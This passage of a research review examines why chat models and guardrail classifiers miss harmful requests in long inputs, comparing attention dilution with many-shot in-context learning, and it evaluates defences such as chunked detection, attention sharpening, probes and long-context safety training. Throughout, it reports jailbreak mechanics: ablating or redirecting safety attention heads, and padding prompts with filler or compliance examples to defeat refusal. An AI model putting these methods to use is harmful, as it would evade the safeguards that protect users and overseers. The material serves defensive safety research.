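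A detector built by Yin, Han and Li provides further evidence that models can recognize harmful prompts without refusing them. It reads activations from heads that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, and it requires no further training of the model. Across ten test sets, its average accuracy score (macro-F1, with a maximum of 1) was 0.85 in Gemma-2B, compared with 0.47 when the model's refusals served as the classifier. In Llama-3-8B, the difference was smaller, 0.89 compared with 0.80. Refusal is an imperfect measure of recognition, since a chat model can reasonably answer some prompts that a moderation dataset labels harmful. But the gap was largest on a test set of disguised requests, where Gemma-2B scored 0.98 with the detector and 0.27 with refusals.

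These findings make it plausible that a chat model could also comply in a long context while still representing the request as harmful. They don't show that this happens, because attacks, unlike ordinary filler, usually contain text designed to oppose refusal. Applying the same analysis to long inputs would help distinguish dilution from a failure to act on recognized harm. If dilution is the cause, the contribution of the harmful words should shrink in most harm-related heads, starting with the least selective ones. If the model still recognizes the harm but another process overrides that recognition, most of these heads should remain active while a smaller group fails.

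### How concentrated safety heads are

Estimates of how many heads a model needs for refusal vary widely.

| Study | Share of attention heads changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yin, Han and Li | 0.8% in Llama-3-8B | Complied with 95% of requests it had refused |
| Yu and colleagues | 3%, along with 0.8% of neurons | Harmful compliance rose from 0.8% to 96.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | About 5% in Llama-3-8B | Began to give detailed harmful replies |
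| *Attributing and Exploiting Safety Vectors through Global Optimization in Large Language Models* (2026) | About 30% | Safety broke down completely |

The studies measure different things. Yin, Han and Li pushed heads away from refusal, which is a stronger change than silencing them, so their result doesn't show that a model has only eight important heads. Huang and colleagues chose a separate set of heads for each prompt. This can make safety look more concentrated than it is, because there may be no fixed set of the same size that works equally well on every request. But they also found that many of the same heads ranked near the top for all 50 prompts they tested on Llama-2. The 30% figure suggests redundancy, but it refers to complete failure, and refusal may become unreliable much sooner.

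Deleting many heads can also damage a model in ways unrelated to safety. Huang and colleagues found no confused replies from an older Qwen model after deleting 50 heads, but 36% were confused after deleting 150 and 46% after deleting 200. Beyond about 200 heads, the four models they tested produced very short or incoherent text. Harmful compliance is meaningful only if the model can still follow ordinary instructions.

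Studies also disagree about which layers contain the important heads. Huang and colleagues report that *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found them mainly in early layers, but their own method found them in middle and late layers. The two-stage account of refusal may explain much of this disagreement. Huang and colleagues rank heads by the refusal direction, which favours heads close to the final decision, while methods that look for the origin of the harm signal should find earlier ones.

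If refusal depends on only a few heads, filler may prevent it by diluting the attention of those heads. Backup heads would make refusal more resistant to the failure of particular heads, but they would protect less against filler, because filler competes for attention in the backups too. They would help most if some of them were selective enough to keep attending to the harmful passage.

Deleting a head may also poorly predict what happens when it attends to the wrong text. Srivastava and Panda (2026) found in *Attention Is Where You Attack* that redirecting attention can weaken refusal even when deleting highly ranked safety heads barely affects it. The effect of long inputs is closer to redirection than to deletion, since the heads still work but attend more to filler.

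Training can spread the refusal mechanism over more attention heads. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models with half of the heads randomly switched off whenever the prompt was harmful. Afterwards, harmful compliance increased much more slowly as they deleted heads. Under four kinds of attack, the share of harmful replies fell from 38–100% to 0–21%, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before. The main comparison is with the original models, so some of the improvement may come from the extra safety training rather than from switching heads off. The study also didn't test long inputs, where the same filler would compete for attention in all the additional heads.

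## Experiments that separate dilution from learning by example

Learning by example could weaken refusal in a long prompt even if the model's harm-detection heads still attend to the final request. Each added example of compliance also lengthens the prompt, so the effects of learning can easily be mistaken for those of dilution.

### A power law for learning from examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, gave several chat models prompts containing up to hundreds of examples of undesirable replies. Claude 2.0 did not pick up the behaviour from five examples but did so consistently from 256. On average, the likelihood of a harmful reply after $n$ examples followed a power law:

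$$-\log P(\text{harmful reply}) = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

A lower value on the left means a harmful reply is more likely. $C$ reflects how strongly the model resists at the start, $\alpha$ reflects how fast it learns from the examples, and $K$ is the resistance that remains no matter how many examples it receives. If $K$ is zero, doubling $C$ multiplies the number of examples needed for a given effect by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised $C$ but barely changed $\alpha$, even when the training included many-example prompts, so it delayed the failure without preventing it.

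Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, followed the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learns compliance from examples the same way it learns any other task. They suggest that this may be due to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next.

However, dilution could also produce a power law. Once the examples far outweigh the request, the softmax formula makes the request's share of attention roughly proportional to $1/n$. If the model's resistance is proportional to that share, dilution alone gives the same equation with $\alpha = 1$. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

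A more informative test varied the topics of the examples. Examples about discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 answer requests involving deception, but examples from every harmful category except deception worked about as well as examples that included it. The number of competing tokens can't easily explain this difference. Learning by example could, because a model could learn a more general rule from more varied examples.

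The power law also describes how likely particular harmful answers are, and this likelihood can rise without the model complying. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the same model complied with almost no requests over most of the range in which harmful answers became more likely. The model may have learned the style of the answers while remaining more likely to refuse than comply.

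### Examples as accumulating evidence

Later work treats examples as evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) model the log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour after $N$ examples as

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = b + \gamma N^{\beta} + a m$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial tendency, $m$ is the strength of a vector that the researchers add to the model's activations, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ describe how evidence accumulates. Because $\beta$ is below 1, each new example adds less than the one before. The equation produces an S-shaped curve in which behaviour changes slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

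Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make statements typical of a certain personality. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the equation's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on average. Adding the steering vector moved the point at which the model switched, and the equation predicted this new point well.

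The vector and the examples contribute separately to the log-odds, so if filler weakened the refusal signal by a fixed amount, it could act like the vector and reduce the number of examples needed. The experiment didn't test this, and it used questions about personality, which are much simpler than harmful requests.

Two related studies also found that such laws can predict behaviour. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, trained models to suppress a behaviour and predicted when examples would bring it back. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) fitted an S-shaped law to models that accept images as well as text. The law includes the number of harmful examples and their share of all examples, and it predicted failures in combinations not used to fit it.

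### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the simplest predictions for a chat model when an experimenter changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the prompt | If dilution is the cause | If learning by example is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add harmless prose | Compliance rises | Little change, or a fall if the prose weakens the influence of the examples |
| Replace harmful examples with harmless ones of equal length | Little change | Compliance falls, unless the model has learned to answer every question |
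| Use more, shorter examples in the same total length | Little change | Compliance rises |
| Repeat the harmful request | Compliance falls | Little change |

The second row doesn't apply to guardrail models, because they may have to judge the examples as well as the final request. For these models, replacing harmful examples with harmless ones removes evidence of harm, so both explanations could predict less detection.

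The fourth row has the least evidence. Takehi and colleagues found that repeating the request modestly reduced refusal failures in agents, as dilution predicts, but their test included no examples of compliance.

### Changing the number of examples at a fixed length

Kim and colleagues varied context length and the number of examples separately in six Llama and Qwen chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They placed text of up to 128,000 tokens before each of 50 harmful requests that the models had refused under a neutral instruction. In most conditions, the prompt began with an instruction to set aside safety rules. GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful.

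The researchers used harmful questions and answers of roughly 1,000, 250 or 60 tokens, so that they could fill the same length with different numbers of examples. The table shows the percentage of requests on which Llama-3.1-70B failed, with the number of examples in brackets.

| Approximate length in tokens | Long examples | Medium examples | Short examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6 (8) | 2 (32) | 68 (128) |
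| 32,000 | 2 (32) | 4 (128) | 23 (512) |
| 64,000 | 3 (64) | 4 (256) | 31 (1,024) |
| 128,000 | 88 (128) | 85 (512) | 80 (2,048) |

At 128,000 tokens, the failure rate was similar whether the prompt contained 128 examples or 2,048. Kim and colleagues conclude that length matters more than the number of examples. The results for Qwen2.5-7B support this more clearly. With 128 examples, the model failed on 2% of requests at 8,000 tokens, 4% at 32,000 and 92% at 128,000.

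The conclusion is too strong for the other lengths and models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the number of examples mattered a lot at 8,000 tokens. With 128 examples, the model's failure rate went from 68% to 4% to 88% as the examples got longer. Neither length nor the number of examples explains that pattern alone. The other four models failed on no more than 14% of requests at 128,000 tokens with any of the three sizes. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B, had failed on about 36% with no examples, so the longest prompts made it safer.

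The sudden jump at the end also doesn't look like ordinary dilution. Doubling the text from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens can at most halve the request's share of attention in a head with fixed scores. Doubling it from 32,000 to 64,000 could have nearly the same effect, yet Llama-3.1-70B's failure rate barely changed with long or medium examples. A steep threshold for refusal could explain the jump, but so could a general breakdown near the models' 128,000-token limit. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the models could still answer harmless questions at that length. They also asked the judge mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so the judge may have counted some confused replies as harmful.

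In a control that replaced the instruction to ignore safety rules with a neutral one, Llama-3.1-70B given medium harmful examples failed on at most 6% of requests up to 64,000 tokens and 78% at 128,000. The jump at the longest length therefore didn't depend on the instruction to ignore safety rules. The failures in short prompts did depend on it, since with two examples the model failed on 49% of requests under that instruction and none under the neutral one.

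### Harmless examples and meaningless prose

Kim and colleagues also replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, essays and meaningless Latin-like text. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's failure rates when instructed to set aside safety rules. With no added text, the model failed on about 3% of requests.

| Text before the request | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
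|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 85 |
| Harmless questions and answers | 90 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 33 |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 61 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Essays | 21 | 91 | 47 | 17 | 15 |
| Meaningless prose | 47 | 56 | 28 | 29 | 95 |

Harmless text could be as damaging as harmful examples, and was often far more so. Kim and colleagues infer that the model doesn't specifically learn harmful patterns. But harmless examples, even meaningless questions and answers, can still teach the model something, because they show an assistant answering whatever the user asks.

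Learning by example, or some other effect of the format, is also a more plausible explanation than dilution for failures in the shortest prompts. A single harmless question and answer, about 250 tokens long, raised Llama-3.1-70B's failure rate from 3% to 83%. Text that short can't do much to dilute a request right at the end of the prompt, but one example of an assistant answering normally may be enough to show the model how to continue under the unusual instruction.

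Essays and meaningless prose are cleaner tests because they contain no examples of an assistant complying, so dilution can explain the increases in failures they cause but learning by example can't. With 8,000 tokens of essays, Llama-3.1-70B failed on 91% of requests. Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate rose from about 2% to 44%. Meaningless prose raised it to 42% at 16,000 tokens.

The type of filler still mattered. Qwen2.5-72B's failure rate reached 29% with essays but never exceeded 7% with meaningless text. Dilution in its simplest form depends only on the number of filler tokens, so this difference suggests that essays also changed the relevance scores or made the model treat the prompt differently.

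Simple dilution also predicts that failures keep increasing with length, but in both Llama-3.1 models they fell after peaking. This may be because filler also diluted the instruction at the start of the prompt. A moderate amount might weaken refusal enough for the model to follow the instruction, while a larger amount might make the model lose track of the instruction and refuse as usual. Changes in the models' ability to follow the request could also produce a similar curve.

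Kim and colleagues used the neutral instruction only with harmful examples, so they didn't show that prose alone can defeat refusal. Fu and colleagues tested ordinary book text without such an instruction and found that it had little effect on most models. The missing experiment would combine prose with the neutral instruction and include harmless requests, to check that the model still answers them. Kim and colleagues also didn't measure attention, a limitation they acknowledge.

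### Why chat training reversed the pattern

Kim and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with the base model, which had no chat training. As the learning account predicts, the base model gave more harmful answers after harmful examples than after harmless ones. The chat model showed the opposite pattern. When instructed to ignore safety rules, it failed on up to 22% of requests after harmless examples. After medium-length harmful examples, it failed on at most 10%, and on none when there were four or more examples.

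Harmful examples still demonstrate compliance, but safety training has probably also made them a sign that the conversation is dangerous. Meta reported using supervised training to defend Llama 3.1 against many-example prompts, which could have taught it to refuse prompts that fit this pattern. Harmless examples wouldn't trigger that defence.

This undermines part of Kim and colleagues' conclusion. If harmful examples both teach a model to comply and act as a warning, they can have less effect than harmless ones even when the model learns from them. The warning resembles the priming effect that related filler had on guardrails.

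### Replacing harmful examples with harmless ones

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested directly whether models learn to answer every question. They presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, without an instruction to ignore safety rules, and ended each conversation with one of 1,404 harmful requests. They varied how many examples were harmful while holding the total constant at values between 4 and 128.

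Compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. It stayed low in GPT-OSS-20B, although the share had a small, statistically detectable effect when there were many examples. If the models had learned only to answer every question, harmful and harmless examples should have raised compliance equally. Dilution also predicts little difference, provided the two kinds of example are similar in length. Dai and Patel limited the length of each example but did not make them equally long.

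They then kept 8, 16 or 32 harmful examples and added harmless ones. They used a regression to estimate how the log-odds of compliance changed with the logarithm of one plus the number of harmless examples. The last column converts each coefficient into the effect of going from 0 to 31 harmless examples.

| Model | Coefficient | Change in the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Fell by about 50% |
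| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Fell by about 46% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | No significant change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Rose by about 12% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B before preference training | +0.092 | Rose by about 38% |

Dai and Patel call the decreases "dilution", but they mean that harmless examples weaken the influence of harmful ones. Dilution as an explanation for missed harm is nearly the opposite idea, because it predicts that added text will increase compliance. In Gemma and Llama, any such effect was too weak to outweigh the benefits of harmless examples. Dai and Patel suggest that these examples remind the model of its role as a helpful and harmless assistant. The harmless examples might also compete with the harmful ones for attention, in which case attention dilution would be making the model safer.

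The last row of the table shows that a model can learn a more general lesson from harmless examples. Such examples made OLMo more likely to comply with harmful requests before preference training, in which a model learns to favour better replies over worse ones, but not afterwards. Because the prompts were the same at both stages, an explanation based only on the number of tokens would need to account for this change. The training could have made refusal strong enough to withstand dilution, or taught the model to distinguish answering ordinary questions from answering harmful ones.

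Changing the order of the examples allows another comparison at fixed length. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Gemma's compliance was about 35 points higher when the harmful ones came last than when they came first. The difference was about 19 points in Llama and 13 in OLMo. All the prompts contained the same text, so neither their length nor the number of harmful examples can explain the difference, and the models seem to learn most from the most recent examples.

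These results conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B failed more often after harmless examples. The two experiments used different instructions, formats, requests and sources of examples, so it is risky to generalize from either one about which kind of example is more dangerous.

### Guardrails on many-example prompts

Chen and colleagues tested six guardrail models on 320 prompts that placed examples of harmful compliance before a final harmful request. Average unsafe recall fell from 93.3% at about 4,000 words to 39.4% at about 64,000. The decline resembles the one with Wikipedia filler, but here the added text was itself harmful. A guardrail that judged the whole prompt would have had more evidence of harm as the prompt grew, as it did with repeated harmful passages.

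The average also combines very different results. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, in its strict setting, caught every prompt, and PolyGuard-7B missed only one. The other four must therefore have averaged about 9% at the longest length. Qwen3Guard had lost much of its recall with Wikipedia filler, so its perfect result here suggests that length alone doesn't stop it from recognizing harm when much of the text is harmful.

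YuFeng-XGuard-8B's main problem was that it usually failed to give a verdict at all. It labelled 10.6% of the prompts unsafe and produced no readable verdict on 88.1%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model imitating the examples in the prompt. If they counted unreadable outputs as errors, as in the main benchmark, the model gave about 38 readable verdicts and got 34 right.

Dilution could still contribute to the average decline. A guardrail that focuses on the final request may give it less attention as examples accumulate, even though the examples are harmful too. Imitation and unfamiliar length could also lower recall, and the published averages don't separate the three causes. Reporting recall only for readable verdicts at each length would remove the most obvious form of imitation. Replacing the harmful examples with harmless prose of equal length would show how much of the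 loss remains without a pattern to imitate.

### Designs that can tell the two apart

Adding more harmful examples both lengthens the prompt and gives the model more evidence for complying, so it cannot distinguish dilution from learning by example. Harmless questions and answers are only a partial control, since a model may learn from them to answer every question. The most useful experiments replace examples with prose, or change the mix of examples while keeping their length, number and order fixed. They should use a neutral instruction and check that the model can still answer harmless requests.

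Measuring attention wouldn't separate dilution from learning by example unless the experiment also controlled the content. Induction heads can learn from examples only by attending to them, which takes attention away from the final request. A fall in attention to the request could therefore be a side effect of learning by example. If learning by example causes compliance, blocking induction heads' attention to the examples should restore refusal, even if harm-detection heads attend to the request no more than before. Restoring harm-detection heads' attention to the request would test dilution, although a stronger harm signal might also restore refusal by overriding what the model had learned from the examples.

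Dilution and learning by example can both act in one prompt because they can affect different parts of the same decision. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) found that some attention heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat promote refusal and others promote continuing the text. Deleting some of these heads raised the rate of harmful replies, while deleting others lowered it. The study didn't use many-example prompts, but filler could plausibly weaken the refusal heads while examples strengthen the continuation heads.

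Suppose a model's log-odds of complying are −6, the examples add 4, and dilution adds 3. The probability of compliance is 0.25% without either, 12% with the examples alone, 5% with dilution alone, and 73% with both. Most of the failures occur only when the two combine, so it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of them. An experiment could test for this by crossing several numbers of examples with several amounts of harmless prose and comparing the results in log-odds. It would also need to vary the position of the prose, because prose between the examples and the request could weaken the influence of both.

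## Remedies as tests of the explanation

If filler causes missed harm by taking attention away from the harmful passage, giving that passage a larger share of the input, or of the attention, should restore detection. Researchers have tried both, mainly to make models safer. A remedy that works supports the dilution explanation only if rival explanations predict that it would fail.

| Remedy | Should help if the cause is | Should not help if the cause is |
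|---|---|---|
| Judge the text in short pieces | Dilution, distraction by distant text, unfamiliar length or learning by example | Intent that no single piece reveals |
| Sharpen attention in selected heads | Dilution | Distraction by text that outscores the passage |
| Compare a long text's activations with those of other long texts | Unfamiliar length, or a harm signal that is weak but still readable | Dilution that has erased the signal |
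| Safety training on long inputs | Any of them | None of them |

Repeating the request and allowing more reasoning, which both helped chat models, are also compatible with several causes.

### Judging the input in pieces

Chen and colleagues tested chunked detection on six guardrail models. It has three steps:

1. Split the input into consecutive pieces of equal length, between 64 and 512 words.
2. Run the guardrail on each piece separately.
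3. Label the whole input unsafe if the guardrail labels any piece unsafe.

A 100-word harmful passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word input but 39% of a 256-word chunk. If dilution is the problem, splitting the input into chunks should restore detection to roughly its short-input level, however long the document is.

The results match this prediction. Without chunking, the guardrails' average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and unsafe recall) fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768. When the text was split into 256-word pieces, it fell only from 81.7 to 78.1.

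However, every additional piece gives the guardrail another chance to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags each harmless piece with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it flags a safe input of $N$ pieces with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

A guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of safe pieces would flag 72% of safe inputs split into 128 pieces. The table shows the results at 32,768 words. The recall figures for chunked inputs are estimates from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

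| Words per piece | Number of pieces | Safe inputs wrongly flagged | Unsafe recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chunking | 1 | 16% | 29% | 40.2 |
| 512 | 64 | 35% | 79% | 77.5 |
| 256 | 128 | 45% | 85% | 78.1 |
| 128 | 256 | 58% | 90% | 77.4 |
| 64 | 512 | 75% | 95% | 76.1 |

With 256-word pieces, the guardrails wrongly flagged 45% of long safe inputs. They flagged about 14% of safe inputs that were only one piece long, so the filler must have triggered a false alarm in roughly 36% of the long inputs, which is an error rate of only 0.36% per piece. Ordinary documents would probably cause more false alarms than this screened filler.

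Some of the recall is therefore accidental, because a false alarm on filler also counts as a success when the input is unsafe. If such alarms occur in 36% of unsafe inputs too, the guardrails recognized the harmful piece itself in about 77% of cases, close to their 79% recall on 256-word inputs. Once the surrounding text is removed, the harmful passage seems to be about as recognizable as in a short input, though this estimate relies on averages and assumes that errors are independent.

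### Routing by length

The best piece size depends on the length of the input, and very short inputs do better without chunking. Chen and colleagues therefore made a routing table for each guardrail. For each of eight lengths, and separately for prompts and replies, the table lists the piece size that gave the best F1 on 70% of the benchmark's passages, or no chunking if that was better. The guardrail first classifies the whole input. If the result is "unsafe", that verdict is final. Otherwise, the guardrail applies the setting in the table.

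On the remaining 30%, average F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0, while the false-positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. The published precision figures imply that unsafe recall rose from about 54% to 84%. If 100 of every 10,000 inputs were harmful, the system would catch about 30 more of them and wrongly flag about 1,200 more safe inputs.

A lower threshold for flagging harm could also raise both recall and false alarms, but it would not explain why $d'$ rose from about 1.0 to 1.5. These values are rough because the averages cover different guardrails and lengths.

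Routing itself contributed little. Across five test sets, the best single chunking setting raised the average score from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full routing procedure raised it to 83.6. The procedure also requires more computation, because the guardrail processes 1.4 times the original amount of text at 256 words and 2.9 times at 32,768 words.

### Where chunking succeeds and fails for other reasons

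Chunking also fixed a failure that dilution hadn't caused. On prompts filled with examples of harmful compliance, YuFeng-XGuard-8B had usually imitated the examples instead of giving a readable verdict. With chunking and routing, it and the other five guardrails caught all of these prompts. A short chunk contains few examples to imitate but still contains harmful text, so chunking can counter learning by example just as well as it counters dilution.

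Chunking should fail when harm is visible only when the pieces are read together, as in the many divided requests from Fu and colleagues in which no fragment hinted at harm. Even a guardrail that never makes a mistake has nothing to flag if it judges such fragments separately. *AprielGuard* makes a similar point about long documents and conversations, where manipulation may unfold gradually. A piece can also look more harmful than the whole, for example when it contains a threat but not the sentence that attributes the threat to a defendant.

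Even when single pieces do reveal harm, false alarms can make chunking useless. *AprielGuard* tests Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that detects attempts to manipulate a model. The classifier can process only 512 tokens at once, so *AprielGuard* splits longer inputs into overlapping pieces and uses the highest score. On public benchmarks, the classifier caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 17% of harmless inputs. On the long agent records, where other guardrails also did poorly, it caught 75% of attacks but wrongly flagged 71% of harmless records, so it barely distinguished between the two, though length may not be the only reason.

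### Changing only how the signal is read

Chunking changes the length, the content and the position of the harmful text at once. Some newer methods give the model the full input and change only how a detector reads the model's activations.

Kramár and colleagues did this with probes for Gemini. Their MultiMax probe takes a maximum over all tokens, where the attention probe described earlier takes a weighted average. If $y_j$ is the processed activation at token $j$ and $v_h$ is a learned vector for head $h$, the score is

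$$f = \sum_{h} \max_{j} \left( v_h \cdot y_j \right)$$

MultiMax uses a maximum, which added tokens cannot lower as long as the existing activations stay the same. It performed better on long inputs than earlier probe designs, even though Kramár and colleagues had not trained it on long inputs because doing so would have cost more than ten times as much. Its better performance is further evidence that averaging can lose a harm signal that the activations still contain. However, this shows dilution inside a probe, and a model's own attention heads may be more selective.

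The softmax probe also raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Dilution by harmless text doesn't readily explain this, which suggests that long inputs shift the probe's scores in some other way as well.

Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, found a large shift of this kind. The guardrail kNNGuard stores a model's last-token activations for 50 safe and 50 unsafe example texts, then classifies a new input by the labels of the closest stored examples. The study measured how often a random unsafe prompt scored higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance, and averaged the results over two models with about 4 billion parameters.

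| Prompts | Stored examples | Where the detector reads activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens | Short | Last token | 0.74 |
| Over 1,000 tokens | Short | Last token | 0.55 |
| Over 1,000 tokens | Long | Last token | 0.72 |
| Over 1,000 tokens | Long | Every 256th token | 0.83 |

Replacing the short stored examples with long ones recovered nearly all of the detector's lost performance. This change doesn't affect what the model attends to, so the last token must still have carried most of the information about harm. The detector failed mainly because activations from long texts differ from those of short ones, which supports the unfamiliar-length explanation. Dilution may still have weakened the signal, since it would have weakened the long examples in the same way.

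The further gain from reading every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores seems more likely to come from the extra evidence that several readings provide than from reduced dilution, which is Ronchetti's explanation. A separate text classifier detected harm about equally well from the first, middle and last 256 tokens of these prompts, so the harm was spread throughout and there was little filler to dilute it. The extra evidence would also explain why the final score is higher than the score on short prompts.

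The same study tested whether the detector could spot answers that a source document doesn't support. On documents over 1,000 tokens, long examples raised the score only from 0.56 to 0.61, and reading every 256th token brought it back to 0.56. The answer comes at the end of the input, so readings taken before it can't show whether the document supports it. Harm that depends on how distant parts of a text relate would cause the same problem.

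### Sharpening attention

Attention sharpening leaves the input whole and divides the relevance scores by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

This widens every gap between scores. Unlike the amplification experiments, it doesn't require knowing where the harmful passage is.

In the earlier example, 50 harmful tokens score 4 higher than 32,000 filler tokens. Halving the temperature raises their advantage from 4 to 8 and their combined share of attention from 8% to 82%.

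In a head with a strong sink, halving the temperature instead lowers the passage's share of attention. If the sink has a weight of 10,000, for example, halving the temperature squares it to 100 million, and the passage's share falls from 6% to 0.15%. Sharpening should therefore exclude heads dominated by sinks.

Chen and colleagues sharpened only the 1%, 5% or 10% of heads that most consistently favoured the harmful passage over the filler. They expected this to exclude sink heads, but their selection score compares only attention per token in the passage and the filler, so a head could send 99% of its attention to the first token and still rank highly. In practice, the top 5% of heads sent 3% to 15% of their attention to the passage at the longest length, so sinks can't have taken all of their attention.

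Sharpening is a more specific test than chunking because it shifts attention toward whichever tokens already score highest. In the earlier softmax comparison, ten harmful tokens received 7% of the attention after dilution and 9% after distraction. Halving the temperature raises their share to 35% in the dilution case but leaves it at 9% in the distraction case, because the distracting tokens score as high as the harmful ones. If the distracting tokens scored higher, sharpening would reduce the harmful tokens' share further.

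Sharpening with routing by length raised average F1 from 64.9 to 76.4 and the false-positive rate from 16.9% to 21.9%. The F1 gain grew with length, as dilution predicts. With 10% of heads sharpened at a temperature of 0.5, F1 rose by 1 point at 256 words and by 16 points, from 40.2 to 56.2, at 32,768 words. Long inputs had much more room for improvement, so other explanations might also fit this pattern. Sharpening the same number of random heads would be a useful control.

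At 32,768 words, chunking with 256-word pieces gained 38 points, more than twice as much as sharpening. The loss that sharpening didn't recover could come from heads that weren't sharpened, from distraction or from length itself. Stronger sharpening, with a temperature of 0.1 in the same heads, didn't close the gap. It gave an F1 of 48.6 at 32,768 words and reduced F1 at 256 words to 79.0, below the score without intervention. At such a low temperature, a few filler tokens that score higher than the passage can take nearly all of a head's attention.

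Results with other kinds of filler weakly suggest that distraction plays a role. Sharpening achieved 71% of chunking's gain when the filler was source code (8.6 points compared with 12.1), but only 50% when it was chatbot conversation (12.0 compared with 24.0). This fits the earlier suggestion that text resembling a request in form makes the request harder to detect, but the samples were small and the fillers differ in other ways.

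### Sharpening as a defence against attacks

Hu and colleagues used sharpening to protect chat models from attacks that draw attention away from a harmful request. They applied it without selecting particular heads. Their version keeps the total attention on the prompt constant and redistributes it within the prompt:

$$\alpha'_i = \left(\sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} \alpha_j\right) \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} e^{s_j/T}}$$

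The researchers tested the defense on attack prompts that had all succeeded against the unprotected models. To measure any loss in ordinary performance, they had GPT-4 compare the protected models' replies to 805 everyday instructions with those of an older model.

| Model | Attacks that still succeeded | Win rate without sharpening | Win rate with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
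| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

On average, 51% of the attacks still succeeded, and the win rate fell by 2.4 points. Lower temperatures blocked more attacks but reduced the quality of ordinary replies further. With Token Highlighter, which instead weakens the input tokens that contribute most to an attack, 48% of attacks succeeded and the win rate fell by 0.2 points.

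Hu and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening could block an attack either by concentrating attention on the harmful request, so that the model may recognize the harm and refuse, or by concentrating it on the surrounding text, so that the model may overlook the request and write something harmless. Only a refusal of the recognized request would support the attention explanation. The attacks worked mainly by distraction, which sharpening should reverse only if the request still has higher attention scores than the surrounding text. Counting explicit refusals and measuring attention to the request after sharpening would show which effect dominates.

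Since old attack prompts can fail against any altered model, Hu and colleagues also reran one type of attack directly against the sharpened models. Its average success rate was 42% without sharpening, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of this improvement came from the more vulnerable models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 63% to 11%, while in Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 11% to 9%.

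### Safety training on long inputs

Training can teach a model to handle long inputs without changing its architecture. *LongSafety*, the project that produced the multiple-choice benchmark LongSafetyBench, also provides 17,000 training examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Each pairs a long context and a question with a safe reply. Training on these examples raised the share of safe choices in all six models tested, by 3 to 15 points, with no general loss of ability on other tasks.

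A control experiment separated the effect of the long contexts from that of the questions and replies. The researchers gave two models general long-context training combined with different kinds of safety data. The table shows the percentage of safe choices on LongSafetyBench.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| General long-context data and an older set of short safety data | 44.7 | 52.3 |
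| General long-context data and the new questions without their long contexts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| General long-context data and the new questions with their long contexts | 54.5 | 63.7 |

More than 60% of the improvement occurred without the long contexts, and including them added another 4 to 5 points. The models may have gained those points by learning to keep attending to harmful text among filler, or by becoming more used to long inputs or to these kinds of documents.

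Other results from the same project suggest that training mostly changed something other than attention to the harmful text. All six models became safer on short attack prompts, where filler isn't the problem. Llama-3.1-8B's score on one set of these rose from 5.9 to 27.6. On LongSafetyBench, safe choices increased more than recognition of harm in four of the six models. Qwen2.5-7B went from recognizing harm in 71% of cases to 76%, and from choosing the safe option in 51% to 67%. Much of its improvement therefore came from acting on harm it already recognized.

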